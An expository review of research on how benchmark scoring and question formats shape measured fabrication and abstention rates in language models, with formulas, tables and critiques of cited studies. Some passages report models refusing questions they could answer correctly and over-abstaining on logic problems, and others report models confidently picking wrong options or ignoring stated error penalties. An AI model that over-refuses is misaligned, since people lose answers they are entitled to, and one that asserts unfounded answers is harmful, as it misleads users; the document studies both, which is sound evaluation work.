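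A developer who compared versions by accuracy alone would reject the check for all four models, but one who subtracted a point for each error would adopt it for all four. This is good evidence that accuracy tables penalise a useful safeguard. The experiment doesn't address whether developers have actually rejected safeguards for this reason.

#### Models that abstain anyway

Some released models often decline to answer, even though this lowers their accuracy. In Kalai and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions, and OpenAI released it although the older o4-mini was more accurate. In 2024, Claude 3 Haiku declined about three-quarters of the questions on the same benchmark, while GPT-4o declined 1%. All these models came out while accuracy dominated the leaderboards, so their developers' other choices must have had a large effect on how often they declined.

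A prompt can override GPT-5-mini's default caution and get it to guess. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit, it declined just 1.5% of the questions.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention by training for honesty, without any reform of the benchmarks. Ravikumar regards this as the strongest objection to his own position. He replies that such training helps mainly when a model recognises that it is unsure, and he conjectures that it doesn't help when a model wrongly believes it knows the answer. He says he would change his mind if training alone brought the error rate below 10% on a suitable abstention benchmark, so his claim is testable, though it is still a conjecture.

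#### Errors that come before any test

Models also produce false answers before anyone scores them on a benchmark. The lower bound on errors described earlier already applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues also give a more exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99% even if the text contains many examples of "I don't know":

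err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

As before, err is the error rate and δ measures miscalibration. N is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers a question can have, which is 364 for a birthday. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples but about 8% for one million. The familiar statement that a model will err on at least 20% of birthdays therefore depends on the training set being very large.

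Pretraining explains where these errors come from, but not why they persist. Kalai and colleagues point out that a non-hallucinating system is easy to build. It could look up a fixed list of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Later training could in principle move a model in that direction, and their argument about scoring is meant to explain why it hasn't moved models further. On this account, fabrication originates in pretraining, and binary grading discourages developers from removing it.

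Research on model internals is compatible with that account but doesn't test it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It compared each model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain, just before each reply began. The difference between these tendencies distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, scoring 0.81 on average, where 0.5 is chance. But the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

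Nguyen and colleagues found that components in the earlier layers of these models build up a tendency to answer, and that later components push towards abstaining but are often too weak to reverse it. A model trained under binary grading might well develop this imbalance, but so might one that learned mostly from text in which people answer questions. The study didn't compare models trained under different scoring rules.

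## How do multiple-choice and true-or-false questions change the measured fabrication rate?

Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 facts and guesses blindly at the other 40. On true-or-false questions it makes 20 errors on average, because half of its guesses are right. On multiple-choice questions with four options it makes 30, and when it has to write out an answer such as a birthday, it makes about 40. The model guesses 40 times in each test, but counting every error as a fabrication makes its fabrication rate look twice as high on open answers as on true-or-false questions.

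| Format | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Four options | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Open answers, and the model guesses | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Open answers, and the model abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Open answers don't always produce the highest rate. A model that declines whenever it doesn't know makes no errors in that format, but it makes 20 or 30 when the test gives it no way to decline. Whether changing the format raises or lowers the measured rate therefore depends on how the model behaves when it can decline.

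### Correcting for guessing

Suppose each question has C options, and a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. A blind guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C, so the average share of wrong answers, w, is

w = (1 − k)(1 − 1/C)

A tester who knows w can rearrange this to estimate the share of guesses:

1 − k = w × C/(C − 1)

To estimate the number of guesses on a true-or-false test, the tester doubles the number of errors, so 20 errors imply 40 guesses. With four options the multiplier is 4/3, so 30 errors imply 40 guesses. For birthdays it is 365/364, so the correction makes almost no difference. Subtracting w/(C − 1) from the model's accuracy gives k directly. Examiners make the same deduction in formula scoring.

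The correction estimates how many answers were guesses, but it doesn't show which correct answers were lucky. It is also imprecise on short tests. Forty blind guesses on true-or-false questions will usually produce between 14 and 26 errors, which gives an estimate of between 28 and 52 guesses.

### When the guesses are not blind

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or finds every option equally likely. Real models often have partial knowledge or believe something false. The table shows the results of a four-option test if the model still knows 60 answers but treats the other 40 questions differently.

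| What the model does on the other 40 questions | Errors | Guesses the correction implies |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all four options | 30 | 40 |
| Rules out two options and guesses between the rest | 20 | about 27 |
| Always picks an attractive wrong option | 40 | about 53 |

Partial knowledge makes the model look better informed than it is, and attractive wrong options make it look less informed. The distortion is larger on true-or-false questions. If a model believes a popular myth on each of the 40 questions, it makes 40 errors, and the correction for guessing implies that it guessed 80 times and knew only 20 facts.

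Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models gain by eliminating weak options. They took five questions about the same article, pooled all 20 options into one list, and asked the model to match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should still find it, but one that relied on ruling out three implausible options now also has to reject the answers to the other four questions.

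On QuALITY, a test of reading long articles, the accuracy of Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, while that of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. Correcting for guessing would put the smaller model's knowledge at about 61%, well above its 46.7% accuracy with the pooled list.

The length of the list doesn't explain the fall. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with answers from unrelated articles, every text model did at least as well as on the original questions. But pooling adds tempting options as well as removing ones that are easy to eliminate, and a check by other models flagged a second defensible answer for 7.5% of the questions. The 46.7% is therefore not a clean measure of Qwen2.5-7B's knowledge. The comparison is still good evidence that ordinary multiple choice inflates the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones.

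### Answer biases

A model that doesn't know an answer may also have a habit of saying "true" or choosing the first option. Suppose that it says "true" to a share b of the statements it can't judge, and that a share s of those statements are true. If its choice is unrelated to the facts, its error rate on them is

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)b

If half the statements are true, the expected error rate is 1/2 for any bias b. The bias matters a great deal if the answer key is unbalanced. Suppose two models can't judge any of 40 statements, 32 of which are true. A model that always says "true" makes 8 errors, and one that always says "false" makes 32.

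A balanced test gives the same score to a model that always says "true" and one that always says "false", even though they make different errors. The first model's only errors are accepting false statements, such as "Kalai was born on 3 July", while the second's are denying true ones. Accepting the false birthday resembles fabrication much more closely than denying the real one, because it commits the model to a specific wrong date. Testers can distinguish these errors by reporting accuracy separately for true and false statements.

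The wording of a true-or-false item can change how often a model agrees. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared items worded as questions with items worded as statements, using problems for which "True" was the correct answer. GPT-4o was 11.67 percentage points more accurate with questions on a set of 300 reasoning problems, but only 0.67 points more accurate on another set. Because "True" was always correct, a model that tended to agree would have scored well without solving the problems. The results don't establish a general bias towards "yes".

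Option position can matter in the same way. A model that picks option A whenever it is unsure will score the same on average as a blind guesser if the correct answers are spread evenly across positions, but it will look knowledgeable if many of them come first. Testers can reduce this effect by averaging scores over different orders of the options. They can also use CircularEval, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every rotation of the options. A blind guesser has a 1 in 256 chance of passing a four-option question this way.

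Changing the order of the answer options doesn't remove every effect of presentation. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. Neutral changes to the option labels and the punctuation around them caused large shifts in accuracy and often changed the models' ranking, even when the evaluation controlled for order. This happens partly because the software that splits text into chunks can merge a label with the characters next to it.

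By contrast, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that changing the labels moved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points for three models on 400 Ukrainian legal questions. A tester therefore needs to vary the labels on their own test before concluding that they are harmless or that they explain a large error rate.

### The same questions with and without options

The cleanest way to measure a format's effect is to keep the questions fixed and remove the options. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) did this with 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks. Twelve models answered each question with its options and then without them, and another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the written answers matched the key. In an independent medical check, an expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts in a sample that covered written answers and reconstructed questions.

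Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with answer options to 50.9% without them, so the share of answers that weren't correct nearly tripled, from 17.7% to 49.1%. Accuracy fell for every model, by roughly 24 to 40 percentage points, and it fell most for MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, which Google built for medicine.

Blind guessing accounts for only about 6 points of the 31-point change, since the four-option correction lowers 82.3% to 76.4%. Elimination and partial knowledge probably account for much of the rest, but the questions themselves might too. Nananukul and Kejriwal used the full public test set of one benchmark and a sample of 1,000 questions from another, and exam questions often rely on their options to show what kind of answer is wanted. The judge checked only whether a reply matched the key, so the 49.1% can include refusals and reasonable answers to vague questions as well as fabrications.

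Options also narrowed the differences between models. On average, each provider's larger model led its smaller one by 13.4 points without options and 10.1 points with them. Blind guessing on four-option questions would shrink a 13.4-point gap in knowledge to about 10 points, because the less knowledgeable model would guess on more questions and so get more right by luck. The match with the observed gap may be a coincidence, since guessing explains so little of the overall fall.

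Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, handled vague questions more carefully. They had people check questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and keep only those that had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without options. This removed more than half of the questions. On the remaining GPQA-Diamond questions, accuracy still fell by over 20% when models had to write their answers, and the best model scored 60%. Questions that can't be answered without their options therefore can't explain the whole effect.

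Chandak and colleagues also compared three formats on difficult mathematics problems, where software can check written answers reliably. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and measured how well each format's results agreed with the checked answers, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| How Qwen2.5-7B answered | How the answer was graded | Agreement with checked answers (π) |
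|---|---|---|
| Wrote its own answer | A small model compared it with the key | 0.97 |
| Judged each option separately as true or false | It had to accept the right option and reject all the others | 0.43 |
| Chose from all the options at once | Its choice had to match the key | 0.26 |

When the model judged each option separately, it was about 50% accurate, close to the 52% for written answers. But agreement between the two formats was low, because the model often got different questions right in each. A true-or-false test can therefore produce a plausible overall error rate without showing which facts the model would get wrong in its own words. With ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were questions that the model got right with options but wrong without them.

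*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes how that can happen with calculation questions. In some responses, the model calculated a badly wrong value and then chose the nearest listed option. In the clearest cases, it first wrote that its value was not on the list. If the nearest option was correct, the test recorded a correct answer and not the false value. The gap remained after the study corrected for chance, even when it accepted calculated answers that were up to 20% off.

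The gap also appears outside written exams. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested two Qwen models on questions that combine different media, some of them deliberately corrupted, and found that accuracy was 25 to 60 percentage points higher when the models chose from options than when they wrote their own answers. Two judge models agreed on 96.6% of the written answers, so inconsistent grading is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. Part of it comes from questions where the right response is to abstain, because abstaining is easier to select than to write.

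None of these comparisons shows that open questions increase fabrication in proportion to the fall in accuracy, because a model given no answer options can also decline to answer.

### TruthfulQA and the clues in its options

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, has both written and multiple-choice versions. In the written version, a non-committal reply counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false, but in the multiple-choice versions the model has to pick from listed answers. A model can therefore do well on the written version by being non-committal, without showing that it would recognise the truth in a list of answers.

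Chandak and colleagues report that Turner and Kurzeja (2025) could often solve a four-option multiple-choice version of the test by picking the "odd one out", without reading the question. This prompted a second version in 2025 that pairs each correct answer with one wrong answer, so there is no odd one out.

Chandak and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to identify the correct answers in benchmarks from the options alone. It chose correctly on 83% of the revised TruthfulQA questions kept out of its training, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Correcting that score for guessing would give an estimate that the model knew 66% of the answers, although it had seen only the options.

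Adding options doesn't reliably solve the problem. MMLU has four options per question and MMLU-Pro has ten, which lowers the score for blind guessing from 25% to 10%. Yet the trained model scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro when it saw only the options. Chandak and colleagues point out that a language model wrote many of the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and suggest that such options may be easier to tell apart from the correct ones.

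These scores measure how much information the options contain, and a model taking the test may not use all of it. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. But models without this training do use such clues to some extent. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, three models answered 400 four-option legal questions that had already passed a filter against this shortcut. With the questions hidden, they chose correctly 31%, 49% and 24% of the time under one version of the prompt. The filter evidently left clues that two of the models could use.

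### When every option is wrong

A test can also leave out the correct option and check whether the model still picks one of the others. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple addition problems with two wrong answers and told them to "respond solely with A or B". A reply passed if it gave the correct sum or pointed out that neither option was correct. In a control test, one of the two options was correct.

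The researchers varied the instructions. One version warned that the answer might be missing, another gave only the basic prompt, and a third told the model to choose an option even if both were wrong.

| Model | Passed with a warning | Passed with no guidance | Passed when told to choose | Accuracy with one right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
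| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, before alignment training | 100% | 99% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after alignment training | 53% | 16% | 16% | 89.1% |

GPT-4o always chose the right sum when it was available, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain why it almost never rejected both options when they were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have been following the instruction to answer with a letter, since a warning alone raised its score from almost zero to 99%.

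Góral and colleagues argue that training a model to be helpful can make it less likely to question an instruction. The results for the two versions of Qwen2-Math-7B fit that account, but DeepSeekMath-7B passed every time after the same general kind of training. A model can also pass by ignoring the required format and writing the sum, so a high score doesn't always show that it detected a fault in the options, especially if it has had little training in following instructions.

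The results also depend heavily on the prompt. Llama 3.1-405B averaged 80% across six wordings of the instruction, compared with 42.5% for the original wording. Letting models write out their reasoning also raised their scores considerably. The paper gives two scores for GPT-4o mini with no guidance, 58% and 0.07%, so its figures for individual models need some caution.

People make similar mistakes. Góral and colleagues gave 50 participants 27 ordinary questions and three with no correct option. Participants identified an average of 2.02 of the three faulty questions, and 14 identified none. They also state that over 80% struggled with these questions, but this conflicts with their other figures, which imply that at least 29 of the 50 participants identified all three.

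All these models date from 2024, but the behaviour persists in some newer ones. Eltahir and colleagues removed the correct answers to two of the five questions in each QuALITY group and allowed the models to reply "none". They presented the same questions three ways: with the pooled list, with only each question's own options, and with those options plus a printed "none of these". The table shows how often selected models still chose an answer when the correct one was missing.

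| Model | Pooled list | Own options | Own options and "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 57.2% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 57.5% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% |

When the correct answer was missing from the options, Qwen3-8B almost always chose a wrong one if only the instructions allowed "none", but did so less than half the time if "none of these" was listed as an option. Its knowledge of the article was the same in both cases. The models answered directly, with extended reasoning turned off where possible, so they might notice more missing answers in normal use.

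Even the wording of the extra option can change the number of false answers. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* gave GPT-3.5 mathematics questions with five options, the last of which was always correct. The model chose that option 16.7% of the time when it was worded "Something else" and 32.3% of the time when it was worded "None of the above". Both are poor results for a test on which blind guessing would score 20%, and GPT-3.5 is now very old.

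### What theory implies for questions with one right answer

Kalai and colleagues' general lower bound on errors gives no useful information about true-or-false questions. The bound takes twice the error rate of a classifier used in their argument and subtracts the ratio of valid replies to possible errors. A true-or-false question has one of each, so the ratio is 1. When the model is calibrated, the classifier's error rate is at most about 50%, so the bound is at most about zero.

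Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a separate result, Theorem 4 in the *Nature* version, for questions with exactly one right answer and no valid way to abstain:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

Here err is the model's error rate, as before, and C is the number of options, or the smallest number if it varies. As in the general bound, the model serves as a judge of which answers are right, but the cutoff can now take any value. G is the set of all such judges, across every cutoff and every setting of the model's parameters, and opt(G) is the lowest error rate that any of them achieves.

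For example, suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question with a probability of 0.7, and the judge accepts an option if the model's probability for it is above a cutoff picked at random between 0 and 1. The judge rejects the right answer with a probability of 0.3. The three wrong options share the remaining 0.3, so it accepts a random one of them with an average probability of 0.1. Half of the options it judges are right answers, so its overall error rate is the average of 0.3 and 0.1, which is 0.2. Multiplying this by the factor 2(1 − 1/4), or 1.5, gives the model's own error rate of 0.3.

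Kalai and colleagues apply the same calculation to any set of questions. At least one cutoff must do as well as the average, so the best judge's error rate can't exceed the random cutoff's. This makes the formula a lower bound. The proof doesn't assume that the model is calibrated, so the δ term from the general bound disappears.

The factor is 1 for true-or-false questions, 1.5 for four options and 1.8 for ten, and it approaches 2 as the number of options grows. If no judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, opt(G) is 1/2 and the bound becomes 1 − 1/C. The bound is then 50% on true-or-false questions and 75% with four options, the same error rates as blind guessing.

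If a model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, opt(G) and the bound are both zero, so the theorem doesn't imply that every model must make errors on true-or-false questions. These questions have a smaller factor because they offer fewer ways to be wrong, which doesn't mean that they make a model more truthful. Changing the options may also change how easily the model can separate right answers from wrong ones. The theorem assumes that "I don't know" is not a valid answer, so it can't predict how often a model would abstain.

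### Is choosing a wrong option fabrication?

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of ..." with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of" before the gap, so the model can't tell them apart and must be wrong at least half the time on average. The *Nature* version calls this error rate a "hallucination rate", while the preprint calls it a "generation error rate".

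A wrong choice arguably counts as fabrication because it can have the same content as a written falsehood. If a user asks whether Kalai was born on 3 July and the model wrongly replies "Yes", the user forms the same false belief as if the model had supplied the date.

Chandak and colleagues give reasons for treating writing an answer and choosing one separately, although their argument concerns ability in general rather than fabrication. A model writing an answer must produce a correct reply from everything it could write, while a model choosing one only has to distinguish it from a few alternatives. A model may pick 3 July from a list without ever producing that date when it writes its own answer, and it may pick the right date even after inventing a wrong one.

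Whether the model was free to reject a falsehood seems to matter more than who wrote it. A model that confirms 3 July when it could have said "I don't know" has asserted something false, and if it had no basis for the answer, it has fabricated. A model that must answer A or B may only be marking the option it finds less unlikely. GPT-4o's choice between two wrong sums is a clear example, since it could identify the right sum when the list included it. Some true-or-false answers are probably also forced choices of this kind. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" to such questions, their models chose it 34.5% of the time.

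Wrong answers on forced-choice items are therefore better reported as wrong choices than as fabrications. To find out how many reflect fabrication, a tester can ask the same items as open questions and allow the model to decline. Suppose a model is asked for Kalai's birthday and wrongly picks 3 July from a list of four dates. If it also gives a false date when asked the open question, it fabricates without the list too. If it replies that it doesn't know, the list produced an error that the model would otherwise have avoided.

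## Do models refuse the right questions when "don't know" is allowed?

A test that allows refusals shows how many questions a model declines, but not whether it declined the right ones. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all, and declines 40 when allowed to.

| The 40 questions it declines | Right answers among the 60 it gives | Accuracy of its answers |
|---|---|---|
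| All the ones it would have got wrong | 60 | 100% |
| A random selection | 36 | 60% |
| Only ones it would have got right | 20 | 33% |

The abstention rate is 40% in every row, although the model in the top row makes no errors and the one in the bottom row declines to answer two-thirds of the questions it could answer correctly.

Testers can try to influence refusals by offering a way to decline, such as an "Unknown" option, or by stating the penalty for an error. Researchers have tested both methods, and the results vary a good deal by method and by model.

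### Adding "Unknown" to a question

Ling and colleagues first measured the effect of adding an option to decline logic problems, then reran the declined problems without that option. They gave three models 1,000 true-or-false items from two collections, FLD and FOLIO. Each item had some premises and a conclusion to judge. FLD contains artificial problems that need up to 20 steps of deduction, and FOLIO contains problems that people wrote in ordinary language. Every item had a definite answer, and half the conclusions were true.

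| Model | Problems | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

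On average, the extra "Unknown" option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. On 2,000 four-option exam questions about science, medicine, logic and general knowledge, the same option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model chose it for more than 7.4% of the questions in any exam.

Accuracy doesn't count the errors that the "don't know" option prevented. The models got about 21% of the logic items wrong without the option and about 6% with it, so it removed roughly 15 percentage points of wrong answers along with 20 points of correct ones. This lowers the models' score if only correct answers count, but raises it if the penalty for each error is more than about 1.4 times the credit for a correct answer.

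To find out what triggered the abstentions, Ling and colleagues relabelled the true-or-false items to look like multiple choice, with A for "True", B for "False" and C for "Unknown". This changed the abstention rate by only 1.7 points on average and 6.3 at most, which suggests that the lettered format wasn't what kept abstention low on the exam questions. Moving "Unknown" to the first or second position also made little difference.

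They then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often as "Unknown", with a difference of at most 6.2 points. One reply stated that the premises didn't settle the question and gave "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

Ling and colleagues blame instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from examples of requests and good replies. Some examples end in an abstention because the problem has no answer, and others because it is too hard for the model. Training rewards both equally, so they suggest that the model learns a general habit of abstaining when the reasoning gets difficult. In the small Gemma models they tested, the instruction-tuned versions abstained more than the versions without that training, but the difference nearly disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters. In Olmo-3-7B,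 adding an "Unknown" option also raised the internal score for "Unknown" much more after instruction tuning than before.

They also argue that the models reach the right answer in their reasoning and then override it, but the evidence for this is weaker. When a separate program found a definite conclusion in the reasoning behind an abstention, that conclusion was right only 52% of the time, about what chance would produce.

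#### Is "Unknown" an admission of ignorance?

Some logic problems in FLD and FOLIO have premises that don't settle the conclusion, and the correct answer to those is "Unknown". A model that can't find a proof either way may wrongly conclude that none exists and answer "Unknown". That answer is a mistaken claim about the problem rather than an admission that the model doesn't know.

This would explain several of the results without assuming a learned habit of abstaining. A long proof is easier to miss than a short one, and abstention did rise with the number of steps. When asked why they had abstained, the models nearly always called the problem unanswerable. An unrelated word could take over the same role because the list had no other option for insufficient premises. Exam questions always have an answer, so the same mistake is harder to make there. The relabelling control can't rule this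 out, because it changed the labels but kept the problems.

Plain factual items would help separate the explanations. If a model had to judge whether Kalai was born in July, "Unknown" could only mean that it didn't know. Ling and colleagues didn't test true-or-false items of this kind, so their 34.5% figure may not apply to such items.

The models chose "Unknown" more often when it was correct. They chose it on 85.1% of items with insufficient premises. In a test with equal numbers of items with sufficient and insufficient premises, about 71% of their "Unknown" replies would be right, compared with 50% if they picked it at random.

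Whether the other "Unknown" replies were false refusals depends on the model and the problems. When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option, accuracy on the declined items ranged from 52.5% to 83.4%. The lowest figure came from GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where it had abstained most. That is hardly better than a coin toss, so the model had good reason to abstain, although Ling and colleagues present this as their clearest evidence that it was not genuinely uncertain.

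### Stating the cost to frontier models

A tester can also state the scoring rule in the prompt, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. For a threshold of 0.75, they add text telling the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%, and that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. For a threshold of 0, the text tells the model to always answer with its best guess.

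A rubric both mentions abstaining and penalizes errors, so comparing prompts with and without one can't separate the two effects. Comparing rubrics that differ only in their threshold isolates the effect of the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, first without a rubric and then with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, so they responded to the size of the penalty as well as to the mention of abstaining.

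#### Why the consistency check changed from a cost to a benefit

The same study tested the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and the system replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. Without a rubric, the check lowers accuracy because it removes some correct answers.

The system can adapt the check to a stated rule. If the rule forbids abstaining, the model chooses the better of its two answers. If the rule penalizes errors, the system abstains when the answers disagree, as before. The table gives each model's average points per question, first alone and then with the check.

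| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, "never abstain" stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including 0. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such safeguards. But the gain in accuracy comes from a different procedure, choosing the better of two answers, which reduces errors without any abstaining. And at a penalty of 1, the check was worth adopting even without a stated rule.

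The scores also show that the models had information about their errors that they didn't fully use. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 with neither the rule nor the check, 0.18 with only the rule, and 0.28 with only the check. Disagreement between GPT-5's answers was therefore a better guide to when it should abstain than its decisions under the stated rule.

#### Which questions did they decline by default?

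The "never abstain" prompt can serve as the second pass that forces a model to answer. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions by default but answered almost all of them with this prompt. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, while its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, compared with 43% of its default answers. Most of its refusals were justified, in the sense that it would have answered wrongly.

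Claude Opus 4.5's refusals look less accurate. Its scores imply that it declined about 33% of the questions by default, and telling it never to abstain raised its share of correct answers by 9 points. This suggests that roughly a quarter of its refusals were false. By comparison, 55% of the answers it gave by default were right, so it too tended to decline the harder questions. Both estimates compare totals and assume that the new prompt changed only the refusals.

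#### Worse than never answering

A model that always abstains scores 0 at any penalty. Without the consistency check, all four frontier models scored below 0 at the two highest penalties. Dongsun Moon lists the four models' scores in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a study of how smaller open models respond to the same rubrics.

| Model | Penalty of 3 (threshold 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (threshold 0.9) |
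|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

The score depends on coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and on how accurate those answers are:

score = coverage × (accuracy of the answers − t) / (1 − t)

The score is negative whenever the accuracy of the model's answers is below the threshold, which is 90% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9. Abstaining more often helps only if the model declines enough of the questions it would get wrong.

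Gemini was right on about 71% of the questions when it answered nearly all of them. At a threshold of 0.9 it scored −1.50, which means it still answered at least 79% of the questions if its refusals were at least as well chosen as random ones. It was the most accurate model but scored lowest at this penalty, presumably because it kept answering.

Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence, but a model that had a good idea of its chances and failed to follow the rule could get the same score. Faulty questions explain little at the highest penalty. If 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, they could lower a model's score by at most 0.30 points at that penalty. At a penalty of 3, they could lower it by 0.12, which is more than Gemini's shortfall of 0.05, so Gemini's result there is inconclusive.

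### Small models respond to the wording

Moon tested the option to abstain and the penalty for wrong answers separately. The main experiments used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. The short factual questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects. One set of prompts used the rubric by Kalai and colleagues. Another added the line described earlier, which told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

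That line raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when it should have raised it. Without the line, the same increase in threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. The table gives the average abstention rate and the rates for some of the models.

| Model | Rubric, t = 0.5 | Rubric, t = 0.9 | With "I abstain" line, t = 0.5 | With "I abstain" line, t = 0.9 |
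|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |

Abstention that is already at 93% can't rise much, so the flat average isn't surprising by itself. But Qwen3-14B's abstention had plenty of room to rise, and it rose by only 3 points.

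Other changes in wording mattered more than the threshold. One paraphrase of the 75% rule produced 35% abstention and another 10%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, with no threshold, produced 55%, compared with 20% for the full rule. A tester who saw abstention rise after adding a scoring rule could therefore easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the stated penalty.

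#### The monotonicity test

Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent as the threshold rose. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that it has Kalai's birthday right. If it follows the rule, it answers at a threshold of 0.5 and declines at 0.75 and 0.9. With an estimate of 40%, it declines at all three. No fixed estimate would lead it to decline at 0.5 but answer at 0.9, because an estimate too low for 0.5 is also too low for 0.9.

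Under the original rubric, the small models made at least one such reversal across the five thresholds on an average of 13.5% of the questions. The rate was 30% to 40% for the three versions of OLMo 3 and less than 9% for each of the other nine models. A low rate is only weak evidence that a model follows the rule, because a model that hardly ever abstains has few chances to reverse a decision. Tulu 3, for example, declined about 5% of the questions.

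A high rate isn't conclusive either, because the stated threshold might change the model's estimate of its chances, or a small change in the prompt might tip a close decision. But a third or more of the decisions is a lot to explain as close calls, and it means OLMo 3's high abstention rate didn't come from applying the rule consistently.

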